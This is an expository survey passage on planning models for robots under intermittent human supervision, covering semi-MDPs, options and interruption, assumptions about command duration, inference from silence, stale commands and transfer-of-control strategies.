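Gebhardt and colleagues use an SMDP to model people rather than robots, predicting when a person leaves one task for another. They chose an SMDP because people switch at decision points, not at fixed intervals. In their study, 211 people, most of them crowd workers, divided a limited time among six tasks such as reading, typing and arithmetic. The model predicted their behaviour at least as well as one that ignored long-term rewards. Earlier studies had found that people tend to switch at the boundaries between subtasks, where switching is easiest. Although nobody in the study supervised a robot, a supervisor with other work to do may also return to the robot at such boundaries, in which case the command intervals would be neither regular nor purely random.

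### Why the mean interval is not enough

If the inspection robot receives a command exactly every 30 seconds, the discount from one command to the next is $0.99^{30} \approx 0.740$. If each second brings a command with probability $p = 1/30$, the mean interval is still 30 seconds, but the expected discount is

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(1-p)^{k-1}\gamma^k = \frac{p\gamma}{1-(1-p)\gamma} = \frac{0.033}{0.043} \approx 0.767$$

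The two differ because a command that arrives early raises the discount factor more than an equally late one lowers it. Waiting 20 seconds instead of 30 raises it by 0.078, while waiting 40 lowers it by 0.071. For a given mean interval, perfectly regular commands therefore always give the lowest average discount factor.

Whether commands arrive regularly or at random can change the plan. Suppose that just after a command the robot can either take a reading worth 0.75 immediately or hold its position for the next command, which will be worth 1 when it arrives. The robot should take the reading if commands are regular, because waiting is then worth only 0.740, but it should wait if they are random, because waiting is then worth more than 0.75.

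The rewards collected between commands change too. If the robot earns 1 every second until the next command, the discounted total is 26.0 with regular commands and 23.3 with random ones. A planner given only the mean interval will get both parts of the Bellman equation wrong for at least one of the two schedules.

The expected discount stays at 0.767 however long the robot has waited if commands arrive at random, but it rises every second if they arrive regularly. With regular commands, waiting is worth 0.755 two seconds after the last one and has become the better choice. The robot can switch to waiting then because its state includes a clock, which regular commands require. The supervisor needs no clock because they choose only when a command is due.

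### A command as an option

An SMDP gives the total result of a command without describing the actions that produce it. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supply that missing detail. They define an option as a course of action with three parts:

- The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start.
- The policy $\pi$ chooses the actions while the option runs.
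- The termination condition $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends on reaching state $s$.

For the command "read the east gauge", $I$ could be every place from which the robot has a route to the gauge. The policy drives the robot there and takes the reading. The termination condition is 1 once the robot has the reading or reaches a state the policy does not cover, and 0 otherwise. At each step the policy picks an action based on the robot's current state, so the robot can still steer round a person in the corridor. A single action is also an option, one that always ends after one step.

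Some commands are hard to express as options. "Keep out of the north aisle" doesn't specify a policy, so a modeller would have to represent it by removing every option that goes through the aisle. "Look for the leak for ten minutes" is awkward because $\beta$ depends only on the present state, and the robot's position doesn't show how long it has been looking. Sutton and colleagues handle such time limits with semi-Markov options, whose policy and termination condition may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

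Options have also been useful where a person and a machine share control continuously. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) applies them to a feller-buncher, a tree-cutting machine. The operator sits in the machine, so the options join tasks of different lengths rather than cover for an absent supervisor.

#### Planning over options

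Take any MDP and any fixed set of options, and let the decision-maker choose only among those options, running each to its end. Sutton and colleagues prove that the result is an SMDP. To plan with an option $o$, a computer needs two quantities for each starting state $s$:

$$r^{o}_{s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\right], \qquad p^{o}_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,P(s',k \mid s,o)$$

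The first is the expected reward during the option, where $k$ is the number of steps it lasts. In the second, $P(s',k \mid s,o)$ is the probability that the option ends in state $s'$ after $k$ steps. The result is a probability that already includes the discount. If the robot is certain to reach the east gauge in 20 steps, for example, $p^o_{ss'}$ is 0.818 rather than 1. The best value available with the set of options $O$ is then

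$$V^*_O(s) = \max_{o}\left[r^o_s + \sum_{s'}p^o_{ss'}\,V^*_O(s')\right]$$

Sutton and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, in which a third of moves go in the wrong direction. Each of eight options takes the agent from anywhere in one room to one of that room's two exits. When the goal is in a hallway, two rounds of calculation with these options give accurate values for the whole grid. With single moves, accurate values spread by only one cell per round.

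The hallway options alone could never reach a goal in the middle of a room, because they all end in hallways. With single moves added, the values were close to correct everywhere by the fourth round. A supervisor who can only name exits has the same limitation, however good the robot is at reaching them. If the model of each option is correct, the plan achieves its calculated value, but that may be less than the robot could achieve with single actions. Extra options can also slow planning.

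Learning from completed commands is slow too, because the standard method updates its estimates only when an option ends. With one command every 30 seconds, that is 120 updates an hour, while the robot takes 3,600 actions. Sutton and colleagues also present methods that learn from fragments of an option, which make better use of the experience between those updates.

### Ending a command early

So far, the robot can't abandon an option that no longer makes sense. Sutton and colleagues consider this limitation unnecessary. Under a rule $\mu$ for choosing options, the robot can compare $Q^{\mu}(s,o)$, the value of continuing the present option to its end, with $V^{\mu}(s)$, the value of choosing afresh, at each step. If the second is higher, it ends the option and chooses again. They prove that this never lowers the value from any starting state, even if the robot doesn't interrupt at every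 opportunity.

The idea of the proof is that, by the comparison just made, switching once and then carrying on as before is worth more than continuing. Each later switch under the same rule can only add to that value.

In the corridor example, the east reading is worth 1 and the west reading 0.9. Suppose the robot has been driving east for four seconds when a door ahead of it closes for 40 seconds. The east gauge is now 56 steps away, including the wait, and the west gauge is 14. The following figures are for a supervisor who can see the door and always orders the better reading.

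| Who can end "read the east gauge" early | Value |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.570 |
| The supervisor, who gives a command exactly every 30 seconds | 0.602 |
| The supervisor, who gives a command each second with probability 1/30 | 0.646 |
| The robot, at any step | 0.782 |

The random supervisor does better than the regular one, even though its next command is 30 seconds away on average, compared with 26 seconds for the regular one. Many random commands come early, when turning back saves the most time. Late commands matter little, because after 31 seconds the door is about to open and the robot should continue east anyway.

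When only a person can end an option, the termination condition has to include the supervisor's timing. If commands arrive at random and each one ends the current option, it becomes

$$\beta_H(s) = \beta(s) + \big(1-\beta(s)\big)\,p$$

The option then ends either on its own or when a command arrives. If commands arrive at regular intervals, a clock replaces $p$, and the option becomes semi-Markov.

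The theorem still covers these interruptions, as long as the supervisor switches only to something of higher value. It guarantees nothing if the supervisor relies on an outdated view of the corridor and orders the robot back just as the door opens.

Letting the robot end options itself always does at least as well, measured by the model's reward, as reserving that decision for the supervisor. But suppose the supervisor sent the robot east because somebody was repairing the west gauge, and the reward doesn't account for the repair. A robot that can interrupt itself will then turn round and drive towards the repairer. Reserving the decision for the supervisor lowers the reward by between 0.136 and 0.180 in this example, which may be a reasonable loss to accept for having a person check the change of plan.

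### Repeating a single action

A simpler way to slow down decisions is to repeat each action several times. In *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues call this action persistence. With persistence $k$, the agent consults its policy at steps 0, $k$, $2k$ and so on, and repeats its last action in between. This is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with longer steps, in which the reward for an action is the discounted sum of the rewards from its $k$ repetitions and the discount factor is $\gamma^k$.

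Persistence can only lower the best achievable value, because the agent gives up chances to react. The loss depends on how fast the agent's actions change its surroundings. Metelli and colleagues still recommend persistence for agents that learn from data. When an action lasts only an instant, its effect is too small to distinguish from another action's, and the agent needs many more examples to learn which action is better.

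Persistence is a poor model of most commands. The east gauge is 10 metres from the inspection robot's starting point, and repeating "move half a metre east" thirty times would take the robot 15 metres, past the gauge or into whatever stands behind it, whereas an option would stop at the gauge. Persistence describes the machines without feedback that Sheridan and Hennessy warned about. It also uses a fixed $k$, which the designer can choose to suit the task, while a robot has to accept whatever interval its supervisor leaves.

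### Advancing from event to event

In an SMDP, the next decision epoch comes when the chosen action ends. When a person is involved, other events can occur before then. To account for this, *DECAF* (Giacomuzzo, Terreran and colleagues, 2024) models a person and a robot assembling furniture, with the state changing whenever the person finishes an action, the robot finishes one, the robot recognises what the person is doing, or the person changes their mind.

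The state records the progress of the assembly, the person's current action, and how long the person and the agent have each been working on their current actions. The model uses these times and the typical length of each action to give a distribution for when each event will occur, and the earliest event determines the next state. The reward is minus the elapsed time, so the best policy finishes soonest.

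The planner doesn't control the person, who follows no set order. Only the person can start a joint action, such as carrying one side of a chair, and the robot joins in once it has finished what it is doing. The robot must stay idle until it recognises the person's action.

The average time to assemble an IKEA chair in simulation rose from 135 to 151 steps as the probability of a change of mind went from 10% to 40%, with 1,000 runs at each setting. Raising the probability of a failed action over the same range had a larger effect, increasing the time from 149 to 210 steps. Ten volunteers then built the real chair, once alone and twice with a robot arm. On average they were faster with the robot and found the work physically easier, though some found it more mentally demanding. Since the comparison was with people working alone, it doesn't show whether the event model was better than a simpler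 planner.

For a supervised robot, the events could be "command arrives", "command lapses" and "robot finishes". Keeping elapsed times in the state also solves the clock problem with regular commands. However, the robot in this study used cameras to watch a colleague at the same table, rather than taking orders from someone elsewhere.

The discount has to depend on the time between events, as $\gamma^\tau$ does in the SMDP. When adapting such a model, it is easy to apply the discount once per event by mistake, which shrinks later rewards far more over a minute containing ten short events than over a minute containing one.

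### Random contact

The models above treat the time between commands only as time in which the supervisor makes no choices. Usually, a supervisor who is out of contact also does not learn what the robot has seen. Al-Husseini and colleagues introduce the semi-decentralised POMDP, a model of a team of agents with a common reward, in which the time until the next contact is random and determines what each agent knows. Agents in contact pool their past actions and observations in a shared memory, and one joint policy chooses actions for all of them. An agent out of contact stores only its own experience and acts on that.

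If every agent is always in contact, the model becomes a POMDP with a single central planner. If none ever is, it becomes the decentralised POMDP that Wu and colleagues extended with human commands. Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that the model also covers messages that arrive a fixed number of steps late and messages that carry a penalty for sending. They give an exact planning algorithm and test it on four standard problems and a simulated medical evacuation in which aircraft and boats carry patients while communication is restricted.

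The time until the next contact can depend on the state and on what the agents do, which is the main advance over a constant $p$. Suppose one of the inspection robot's routes goes behind a steel tank that blocks its radio for 20 seconds. On an open route, the expected discount to the next command is 0.767. On the route behind the tank, it is $0.99^{20} \times 0.767 \approx 0.628$, and a planner can account for this difference when choosing a route.

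The model describes who has which information, but not who has authority. The supervisor and the robot would be one team, with a joint policy deciding for both whenever they were in contact. A modeller who wants the supervisor to be able to overrule the robot has to add that separately. In the basic model, contact is also instant and error-free, and the supervisor always combines the shared information perfectly, which a person returning after three hours to a long list of observations probably won't do.

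### A slow planner with a fast executor

Robot engineers often join two decision rates without solving any of these equations. They run a slow planner and a fast executor side by side, with software between them that decides which command is in force. *Cortex* (2026) describes such a system for a two-armed robot that does chemistry and kitchen tasks, with an AI model rather than a person as the slow planner.

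The planner processes camera images about twice a second. It keeps a short written record of what the robot has done and names the subtask the robot should work on, such as "pick up the glass beaker". It has to choose from 32 basic skills. The executor, a second model, produces movements for the current subtask about ten times a second.

The software between the planner and the executor accepts a new subtask only if the executor has a matching skill and the planner isn't switching back and forth abnormally fast. Otherwise the executor keeps following the last accepted command without interruption. In options terms, the executor supplies the policy, while the planner and this software control the termination condition. When the robot twice failed to grasp a stopper, the planner kept the same subtask until a third attempt succeeded.

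Holding a command can leave the robot stuck. The executor may finish a movement without the planner detecting that it has finished, and then each waits for the other. If a set time passes without an accepted change of command, the robot makes a small, slow movement that gives the cameras a different view but does not advance the task. From the new view, the planner may detect that the subtask is done.

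The designers tested the robot on two procedures of 14 subtasks each, with 20 trials per method. A person took the planner's place in one set of trials:

| Source of the subtasks | Stirring a chemical: success | Washing a beaker: success |
|---|---|---|
| None; the executor receives the whole instruction | 0% | 0% |
| AI planner | 65% | 55% |
| Person | 75% | 70% |

The difference between having no planner and having either a human or an AI planner is large. The human planner had two more successful trials than the AI planner in one procedure and three more in the other, which is too small a difference to be sure that the human planner is better.

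Simulated tests show that a slow planner can also lower the success rate. On LIBERO-Long, a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, the executor succeeded 92.4% of the time alone and 95.5% with the planner trained to work with it. Its success rate fell to 91.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the planner and to 72.0% with GPT-5.4. According to *Cortex*, general-purpose planners sometimes assign subtasks that the robot cannot physically carry out at that moment. All these figures measure whole systems, so they don't show how much command holding contributes.

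They also don't show what would happen if the supervisor were absent. The planner checks the scene every half second, while the inspection robot's supervisor checks it every 30 seconds. Keeping the command "pick up the beaker" active for half a second after the beaker has rolled away does little harm, but keeping it active for half a minute is riskier. If commands never expire, the system relies on somebody noticing the problem.

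In another arrangement, the lower level decides when a command ends. In Lee, Baek and colleagues' *RobotUse* (2026), a main agent sets a subgoal in words, and a subagent pursues it through as many movements as it needs. The subagent returns control, with a report of what happened and why, when it finishes or finds that the subgoal or its limits need reconsidering. The system completed 45% of 120 simulated trials, against 38% for the best of the competing systems that write code or call ready-made skills. Here too, the main agent is an AI model, the same one that runs the subagent, and it reads each report as soon as it arrives. A person might not read the report for an hour, and the robot would need something safe to do until then.

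## How long a command is assumed to last

An agent that plans under a command has to estimate how far ahead that command will still matter. Let $D$ be the command duration in steps. An assumption about duration then comes down to a rule for $P(D>k)$, the chance that the command is still in force after $k$ steps. Six such rules are common:

| The command lasts | Chance that it is still in force after $k$ steps | Resulting behaviour |
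|---|---|---|
| A fixed time $d$ | 1 if $k<d$, otherwise 0 | The agent relies on the command completely until step $d$, then not at all |
| Until a random end, with the same chance $p$ at every step (geometric) | $(1-p)^k$ | The command's future importance shrinks by the same proportion every step, whatever its age |
| A time drawn from a general distribution | $\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-h(i))$, where $h(i)$ is the chance of ending at step $i$ after lasting that long | The agent's plan changes as the command ages, so it needs a clock |
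| Until the task is done | The chance that the task is unfinished after $k$ steps | The agent keeps trying, possibly for ever |
| Until the next command | The chance that no command arrives in $k$ steps | The agent always has a command, however long the supervisor stays away |
| Until a stated expiry at step $e$ | 1 if $k<e$, otherwise 0 | The agent changes to its default behaviour at step $e$ |

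A fixed time and a stated expiry use the same formula, but the designer sets the fixed time for every command, while the supervisor sets an expiry for a single command and sends it with that command. The effect of an expiry depends on whether the command is a permission or a ban. If the supervisor is late in renewing an inspection robot's permission to enter the north aisle, the robot stands idle, but if the supervisor is late in renewing a ban on entering, the robot may drive in among people who are still working there.

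A command that lasts until the task is done may never end if the task turns out to be impossible. In *HEIR* (2026), an AI model directs a mobile robot by giving it subgoals, each with a completion condition. At each decision, the model chooses to continue, switch to another subgoal or declare the task done. The system also prompts the model for a new decision whenever the robot has hardly moved for 20 seconds (less than a centimetre at the base and less than 0.05 radians at each joint). Stopping doesn't count as finishing, because the robot may have stalled or failed. This backup works because the model, unlike a human supervisor, is always available to make a new decision.

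When several rules limit how long a command lasts, the command ends at the earliest limit. Suppose a command expires after 60 seconds or when a new one replaces it, and new commands arrive at random every 30 seconds on average. Only 13% of commands last the full 60 seconds, because a new one usually arrives sooner.

### A shortcut with a hazard ahead

A wrong assumption about duration can turn a sensible choice into a costly one. Suppose that the inspection robot can take a shortcut that gains 10 units. Sixty steps later the shortcut leads to a hazard that costs 50 units, unless a new command arrives first. Each command holds until the next one, so the command duration equals the command interval, and the shortcut is worth

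$$V = 10 - 50\,P(D>60)$$

The formula leaves out discounting and assumes that any command arriving in time prevents the harm. The supervisor might not have noticed the hazard, and then the shortcut is worth less than the formula gives.

| Command interval | Chance of no command in 60 steps | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 steps | 0% | 10 |
| Random, mean 30 steps | 13% | 3.5 |
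| Random, mean 120 steps | 61% | −20 |

A robot that assumes commands arrive exactly every 30 steps takes the shortcut and expects to gain 10. If commands actually arrive at random, 120 steps apart on average, it loses an average of 20 per shortcut. It may be slow to discover this because about four in ten shortcuts still end well.

The margin for error is small. The shortcut neither helps nor hurts when the chance of no command is 20%, which for random commands means an average interval of about 38 steps. A designer who measures the average as 30 seconds when it is really 40 would expect a small gain but get a small loss.

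The robot needs to know how the intervals between commands vary, as well as their average. Suppose the supervisor works in bursts, with four intervals of 5 seconds followed by one of 130. The mean is still 30 seconds, but one interval in five is now long enough for the robot to reach the hazard. A shortcut begun just after a command therefore has an expected value of zero. If the robot comes across the shortcut at a random moment, the expected value falls to −13, because the robot is probably in a long interval, since these take up 130 of every 150 seconds.

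### Expecting too little correction

A robot can also overestimate the time between commands. If it assumes that commands arrive at random every 120 steps on average when the true average is 30, it values the shortcut at −20 and refuses it, giving up an average gain of 3.5. If commands come exactly every 30 steps, it gives up the full gain of 10.

Some planners make no assumption about duration. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) describes a planner for production work shared by people and robots. The robot cannot control its human colleagues, so the planner has to make and carry out plans without any hypothesis about how long their tasks will take. That is reasonable when the robot can wait for a colleague to finish. A robot that applied the same rule to the shortcut would have to allow for an interval of more than 60 steps. Its worst case would then be −40,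 so it would never take the shortcut, no matter how attentive its supervisor was.

A robot that expects no correction can also be too ready to act on a stale command. Suppose that an hour ago the supervisor ordered the robot to close a valve now. Closing it gains 10 if the order still fits the circumstances and loses 30 if they have changed. The robot estimates an 80% chance that the order still fits, so closing the valve immediately has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$.

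The robot could instead wait a minute, which lowers its reward by 1, in case a new command confirms or cancels the order. If the robot assumes no command will come, waiting is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so it closes the valve at once. If commands actually arrive at random every 30 seconds on average, the chance of one arriving within the minute is 87%, and waiting is worth about 6.2.

Assuming a long interval before the next command makes the robot reluctant to take the shortcut, where that command could correct a bad choice, but too quick to act at the valve, where the command would bring information worth waiting for. A designer therefore can't make the robot safe simply by making this assumption.

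### Why geometric durations fit badly

Many models give a command the same chance of being replaced at every step, because the agent then doesn't have to track how long the command has been in force. The drawback is an odd distribution of durations, in which one step is always the most likely. With one-second steps and a mean of 30 seconds, a command is nearly three times as likely to last exactly one second as exactly 30.

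The same problem arises in hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence of events as generated by states that nobody observes directly. For example, a modeller might infer an operator's activities, the states, from mouse clicks. If the chance of remaining in state $i$ for one more step is $a_{ii}$, the chance of remaining for $j$ more steps is $a_{ii}^{\,j}$, so the time spent in a state must follow a geometric distribution. *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (Johnson and Willsky, 2012) argues that this is wrong for many kinds of real data. To fit such data, a model that can add states as it learns may create unnecessary ones and switch between them unrealistically fast.

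A hidden semi-Markov model does not require the time spent in a state to follow a geometric distribution. Whenever the process enters a state, the model draws a duration from that state's distribution. The process stays there for that long and then moves to a different state. The ordinary hidden Markov model is the special case in which every duration is geometric.

*Predictive models of human supervisory control behavioral patterns using hidden semi-Markov models* (Boussemart and Cummings, 2011) applied this method to records of 49 ten-minute sessions in which one person supervised a team of simulated unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles. The selected model had five hidden states. Three corresponded to planning, such as changing a vehicle's goal or route, and lasted an average of 8 seconds. The other two, in which the person searched camera images for a target, averaged 25 seconds.

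The longest search took 45 seconds. Under a geometric distribution with the same mean, about 17% of searches would have lasted longer than that, and the most common length would have been half a second, the model's time step. If an operator has been searching for 40 seconds, the search will probably end soon, but a waiting vehicle that assumed a geometric distribution would predict another 25 seconds. These figures measure how long a supervisor stays busy, not how long a command remains in force, but they still help to predict when the next command can come.

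Modeling durations realistically requires more data because it adds parameters to estimate. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) gives the number added by several duration distributions. With $K$ states, a Poisson distribution adds $K$ parameters and a negative binomial adds $2K$. A free-form distribution, with a separate probability for every possible length up to $V_{\max}$, adds $K(V_{\max}-1)$. For five states and a maximum of 90 half-second steps, the three distributions add 5, 10 and 445 parameters.

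Boussemart and Cummings compared their models by a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Every semi-Markov model with Gaussian (bell-shaped) durations scored better than the one with free-form durations. Their best ordinary hidden Markov model scored better still, but the scores of the two kinds of model are not directly comparable because the semi-Markov data used a finer time scale. They conclude that the simpler model would probably generalise better to new people, but cannot use or supply the timing information that supervisors of fast-moving systems often need.

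This model also needs more computation than the ordinary one. For a record of $T$ steps and $N$ states, Johnson and Willsky say the work for one pass through the data is proportional to $T^2N + TN^2$, compared with $TN^2$ for the ordinary model. For an hour of one-second steps and five states, that is about 65 million operations instead of 90,000. Limiting durations to 90 steps reduces this to 1.7 million. Their learning procedure also needs far fewer passes than the ordinary one, which offsets the extra work.

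The same substitution is possible in decision models. Najafi and Mirzaei (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins*, plan repairs to software copies of physical machines. They describe their MDP as a semi-Markov process whose holding times happen to be geometric, and propose that a measured distribution could replace these without changing the decision layer. This suits a decision-maker who acts only when a holding time ends, but the inspection robot acts every second in between, so it would also need to track how much time has passed since the current holding time began.

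A robot could learn its supervisor's habits while it works. *Small Variance Asymptotics for Non-Parametric Online Robot Learning* (Tanwani and Calinon, 2016) describes an algorithm that recognises what a remote operator is trying to do with a two-armed robot. It stores the mean and standard deviation of each state's duration, updates them as new data arrive, and then discards the data. Storing the same two figures for each type of command would take almost no memory, but they would be a poor description of a supervisor who works in bursts.

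### Learning from silence

A log of past commands always ends with an interval that is still running. Johnson and Willsky account for such an unfinished segment by adding a term for the chance that it lasts longer than the time observed so far. A robot that leaves this term out will ignore the current silence. Suppose the inspection robot has recorded four intervals of 30 seconds and has then received no command for five minutes. The completed intervals alone give an average of 30 seconds. Including the silence gives four commands in 420 seconds, or an average of one every 105 seconds if commands arrive at random.

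What the robot should conclude from silence depends on what it knows about the timing of commands. If commands come exactly every 30 seconds, 20 seconds of silence mean the next one is 10 seconds away. With the supervisor who works in bursts, 6 seconds of silence mean the long gap has begun and has 124 seconds left. If each second brings a command with a known probability of 1/30, the expected wait stays the same however long the silence has lasted. The chance of no command in the next minute is 13%, whether the robot has waited a second or an hour.

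A robot usually doesn't know the rate, and then silence is evidence that it is low. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of commands per second, and suppose the robot describes its uncertainty about $\lambda$ by a Gamma distribution with shape $a$ and rate $b$, whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. The chance of hearing nothing for $t$ seconds is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the two gives another Gamma distribution with the same shape and with $b+t$ in place of $b$. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty gives

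$$P(\text{no command in the next } u \text{ seconds} \mid t \text{ silent seconds}) = \left(\frac{b+t}{b+t+u}\right)^{a}$$

With a shape of 2 and a rate of 60 seconds, the robot initially expects an average of two commands per minute (a mean $\lambda$ of 1/30 per second). The chance of no command in the next minute is $(60/120)^2 = 25\%$. After a silent minute it rises to $(120/180)^2 \approx 44\%$, and after five silent minutes to 73%. If a command arrives at the end of the first minute, the shape rises to 3 and the chance is 30% instead of 44%.

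The expected wait also grows during silence. For a shape of 2 it equals $b+t$, so it increases by one second for every second of silence, from 60 seconds at the start to 120 seconds after a minute.

The shortcut is worth 3.5 when the command rate is known to be one every 30 seconds. If the average rate is the same but the true rate is uncertain, the shortcut is worth −2.5 at the start and −12 after a minute without a command. Its value drops because the supervisor might be very slow.

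The Gamma calculation still assumes a steady rate, but supervisors take breaks and radio links fail. Suppose the robot knows that a supervisor who is present gives commands at random times, every 30 seconds on average, but thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody is there. After one minute of silence that chance rises to 46%, and after two minutes to 87%. A regular signal showing that the link works would rule out a broken radio but not an absent supervisor.

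Silence can also mean approval when a supervisor is watching closely and intervenes only if something is wrong. An absent supervisor's silence is not evidence either way. A robot that treats every silence as approval will count a very long one as the strongest approval, even though that is when the supervisor is most likely to be away.

### Late, lost and stale commands

So far every command has reached the robot immediately. *A Unified Approach to 3 Basic Challenges in Shared Autonomy* (Trautman, 2015) considers an operator who steers a vehicle by video. The picture takes one second to reach the operator and the command takes another second to return, so the command is based on a picture that is two seconds old when it reaches the vehicle. Carrying out the command literally could make the vehicle unstable, but the command still contains information about where the operator wanted to go.

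Trautman therefore proposes that the vehicle treat a command as a measurement of the operator's intention at the time it refers to. The model is

$$p(h,f \mid z^{h}_{1:t-2},\, z^{R}_{1:t}) \propto \psi(h,f)\; p(h \mid z^{h}_{1:t-2})\; p(f \mid z^{R}_{1:t})$$

Here $h$ is the operator's intended commands over time and $f$ is the robot's path. The robot has the operator's commands $z^h$ up to two seconds ago and its own measurements $z^R$ up to the present. The function $\psi$ is large when $h$ and $f$ agree. The robot finds the most probable pair of $h$ and $f$, carries out the next step of $f$, and recalculates when a new measurement arrives.

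Each of the two courses is modeled as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. The uncertainty about a course generally grows with the time since the last measurement. An old command therefore gives less information about what the operator intends now and has less influence on the path. The model handles a lost command the same way, as one fewer measurement.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the operator orders a heading of 0°, the robot's own plan is for 30°, and $\psi$ forces the two to agree. If both distributions are normal, each heading's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. Let the plan's variance be 100 and the command's be 25 when issued, with the command's rising by 50 every second.

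| Age of the command | Weight of the command | Resulting heading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 80% | 6° |
| 2 seconds | 44% | 17° |
| 30 seconds | 6% | 28° |

Gradual fading suits a joystick, because an operator who wants to continue in the same direction sends more commands. It suits other commands much less. "Keep out of the north aisle until six" is as binding at five o'clock as at noon, and a stop order that lost nearly half its influence in two seconds would be dangerous. A robot that receives both kinds needs a different duration rule for each, with gradual fading only for commands that become weaker evidence of what the supervisor wants as they age.

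Trautman warns that the results depend heavily on the model of the operator. An overconfident model makes the robot give too much weight to mistaken commands, while an underconfident one makes it rely too much on its own plan, so it may not follow commands. As more commands go missing, control passes gradually to the robot, much as the ground vehicle described by Hepworth and colleagues gained freedom in a communications dead zone. If the robot is also unsure of its own path, Trautman hopes at best for a gradual decline in performance. The paper is a proposal without experiments, so it leaves open how quickly a command's influence should fade.

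A command can also be stale without any delay in the link if the supervisor based it on old data. An hour-old command, however, may still fit if nothing has changed. For a robot capturing a satellite, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* suggests giving the decision-making software each observation's age along with its uncertainty, so that missed updates are not hidden. The robot may then approach more slowly or look again before making contact if its observations are old. Commands could similarly include the time of the data the supervisor was looking at. Numbering commands would also let the robot detect a missing one, for example when command 14 arrives after command 12.

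### Mars rovers

Mars rovers are the clearest case of a largely known command interval. They receive one plan per sol, so it is nearly accurate to assume a fixed duration. A rover can compare the time of a hazard with the time of the next plan instead of using the probability that a command arrives in any given second.

Suppose a rover faces the same shortcut, with a gain of 10 and a possible loss of 50, and the next plan is due in 20 hours. If the hazard is 10 hours away, no command can arrive in time, and the shortcut is worth −40. If the hazard is 30 hours away, the shortcut is worth 10. If one plan in twenty misses its slot and arrives a sol later, that value drops to 7.5.

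Silence also means something different for the rover. Nineteen hours of silence give it no reason to revise its estimate, because no plan was due. If a plan is then an hour overdue, it has probably missed its slot, and the rover may have to wait another sol. The longest silences are predictable too, because the team knows in advance when the Sun will block communication and can send commands that cover the whole period.

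A command can become outdated even when the time until the next one is known. By the end of a one-sol plan, the pictures it was based on are more than a day old. Day-old plans can still work because the rocks ahead of a rover usually haven't moved, and much of what changes is the rover's own position and condition. In a plant full of people and forklifts, a day-old route would be of little use, even if the next one arrived on time.

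### Experiments on the assumption

Experiments that directly vary the assumed duration are hard to find. The closest is in *Less Is More*, by Chipalkatty, Droge and Egerstedt, which studies a robot that follows a person's steering while making sure it ends up in a target region. At every step, the controller predicts the person's inputs over a number of future steps, called the horizon. It then finds the inputs closest to the predicted ones that still bring the robot to the target region. It applies only the first of these and starts again.

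The simplest prediction is that the person will keep giving the current command until the end of the horizon, so the predicted sequence is $\{v_k, v_k, \ldots, v_k\}$. A more elaborate method fits a linear rule to the person's recent commands, so it can pick up regular patterns in the steering. The controller can also shorten its horizon when the fitted rule reproduces the recent commands badly.

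The prediction is likely to be wrong over a long horizon, but a short horizon forces the robot to head for the target region quickly, and it may then depart sharply from what the person wants.

In a navigation task modelled on search and rescue, the simplest prediction methods did better than the complex ones. Chipalkatty and colleagues attribute this to feedback between the prediction and the operator. A new prediction changes how the robot moves, the operator reacts to the movement, and the reaction makes the prediction less accurate. Operators changed their inputs considerably when the horizon varied.

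This is a good reason to prefer a rule that supervisors can anticipate, but weak evidence for holding a command during a long absence. The operators were steering continuously and the controller replaced its prediction at every step, so a mistaken prediction affected the robot only briefly. The inspection robot might act on one for half a minute.

Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *HARPS*, varied a related assumption, the chance that a person will answer a question. In their simulation, a drone hunted a moving target and could ask a remote person where it was. The simulated person was available 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time, and the drone's planner assumed one of the same five figures. They ran every combination 50 times. The drone caught the target more often when the person was available more often, but the availability its planner assumed made little difference.

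That result is reassuring only where mistakes have minor consequences. A drone that overestimates its helper wastes a question, incurs a small penalty in the planner's reward function, and continues the search. A robot that overestimates its supervisor on the shortcut loses 50 units. Burks and colleagues' design would transfer easily to command intervals. An experiment could use true means of 30 and 120 seconds, test the planner with each of those values as its assumed mean, and include a task in which some mistakes are irreversible.

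## Asking for a decision and waiting for the answer

In the cases so far, the supervisor decides when to give a command. An agent can also request a decision when it is unsure what to choose, but then it has to plan for an answer that may come in a second, in an hour or not at all. Many early systems did not plan for this. LookOut, a calendar assistant from 1999, chose between acting, doing nothing and asking its user, but had no plan for a user who didn't reply. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) presents a model centred on the possibility that no reply comes.

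### Transfer-of-control strategies

The model grew out of Electric Elves, an office assistant at the University of Southern California that gave each user a software agent called Friday. Before a meeting, Friday had to decide whether to tell the other participants that its user would attend. The user could usually make the best decision but might be away from the screen, and a delay could keep the other participants waiting.

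A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of steps the agent plans in advance. Each step either gives a person or agent control of the decision, usually for a limited time, or changes the arrangements with other people to buy time. Scerri and colleagues write H for the human, A for the agent and D for a change of arrangements. Under H(5)A, Friday asks the user, waits up to five minutes and then decides by itself. Under HDA, it asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides if there is still none. The strategy ends as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

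The value of a strategy depends on four things:

- $Q_e(t)$ is the expected quality of a decision that person or agent $e$ makes at time $t$, including the cost of possible mistakes.
- $f_e(t)$ is the probability density of $e$'s response time.
- $W(t)$ is the total cost of having waited until time $t$. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm.
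- A change of arrangements has a cost $\kappa$ and buys an amount of time $v$.

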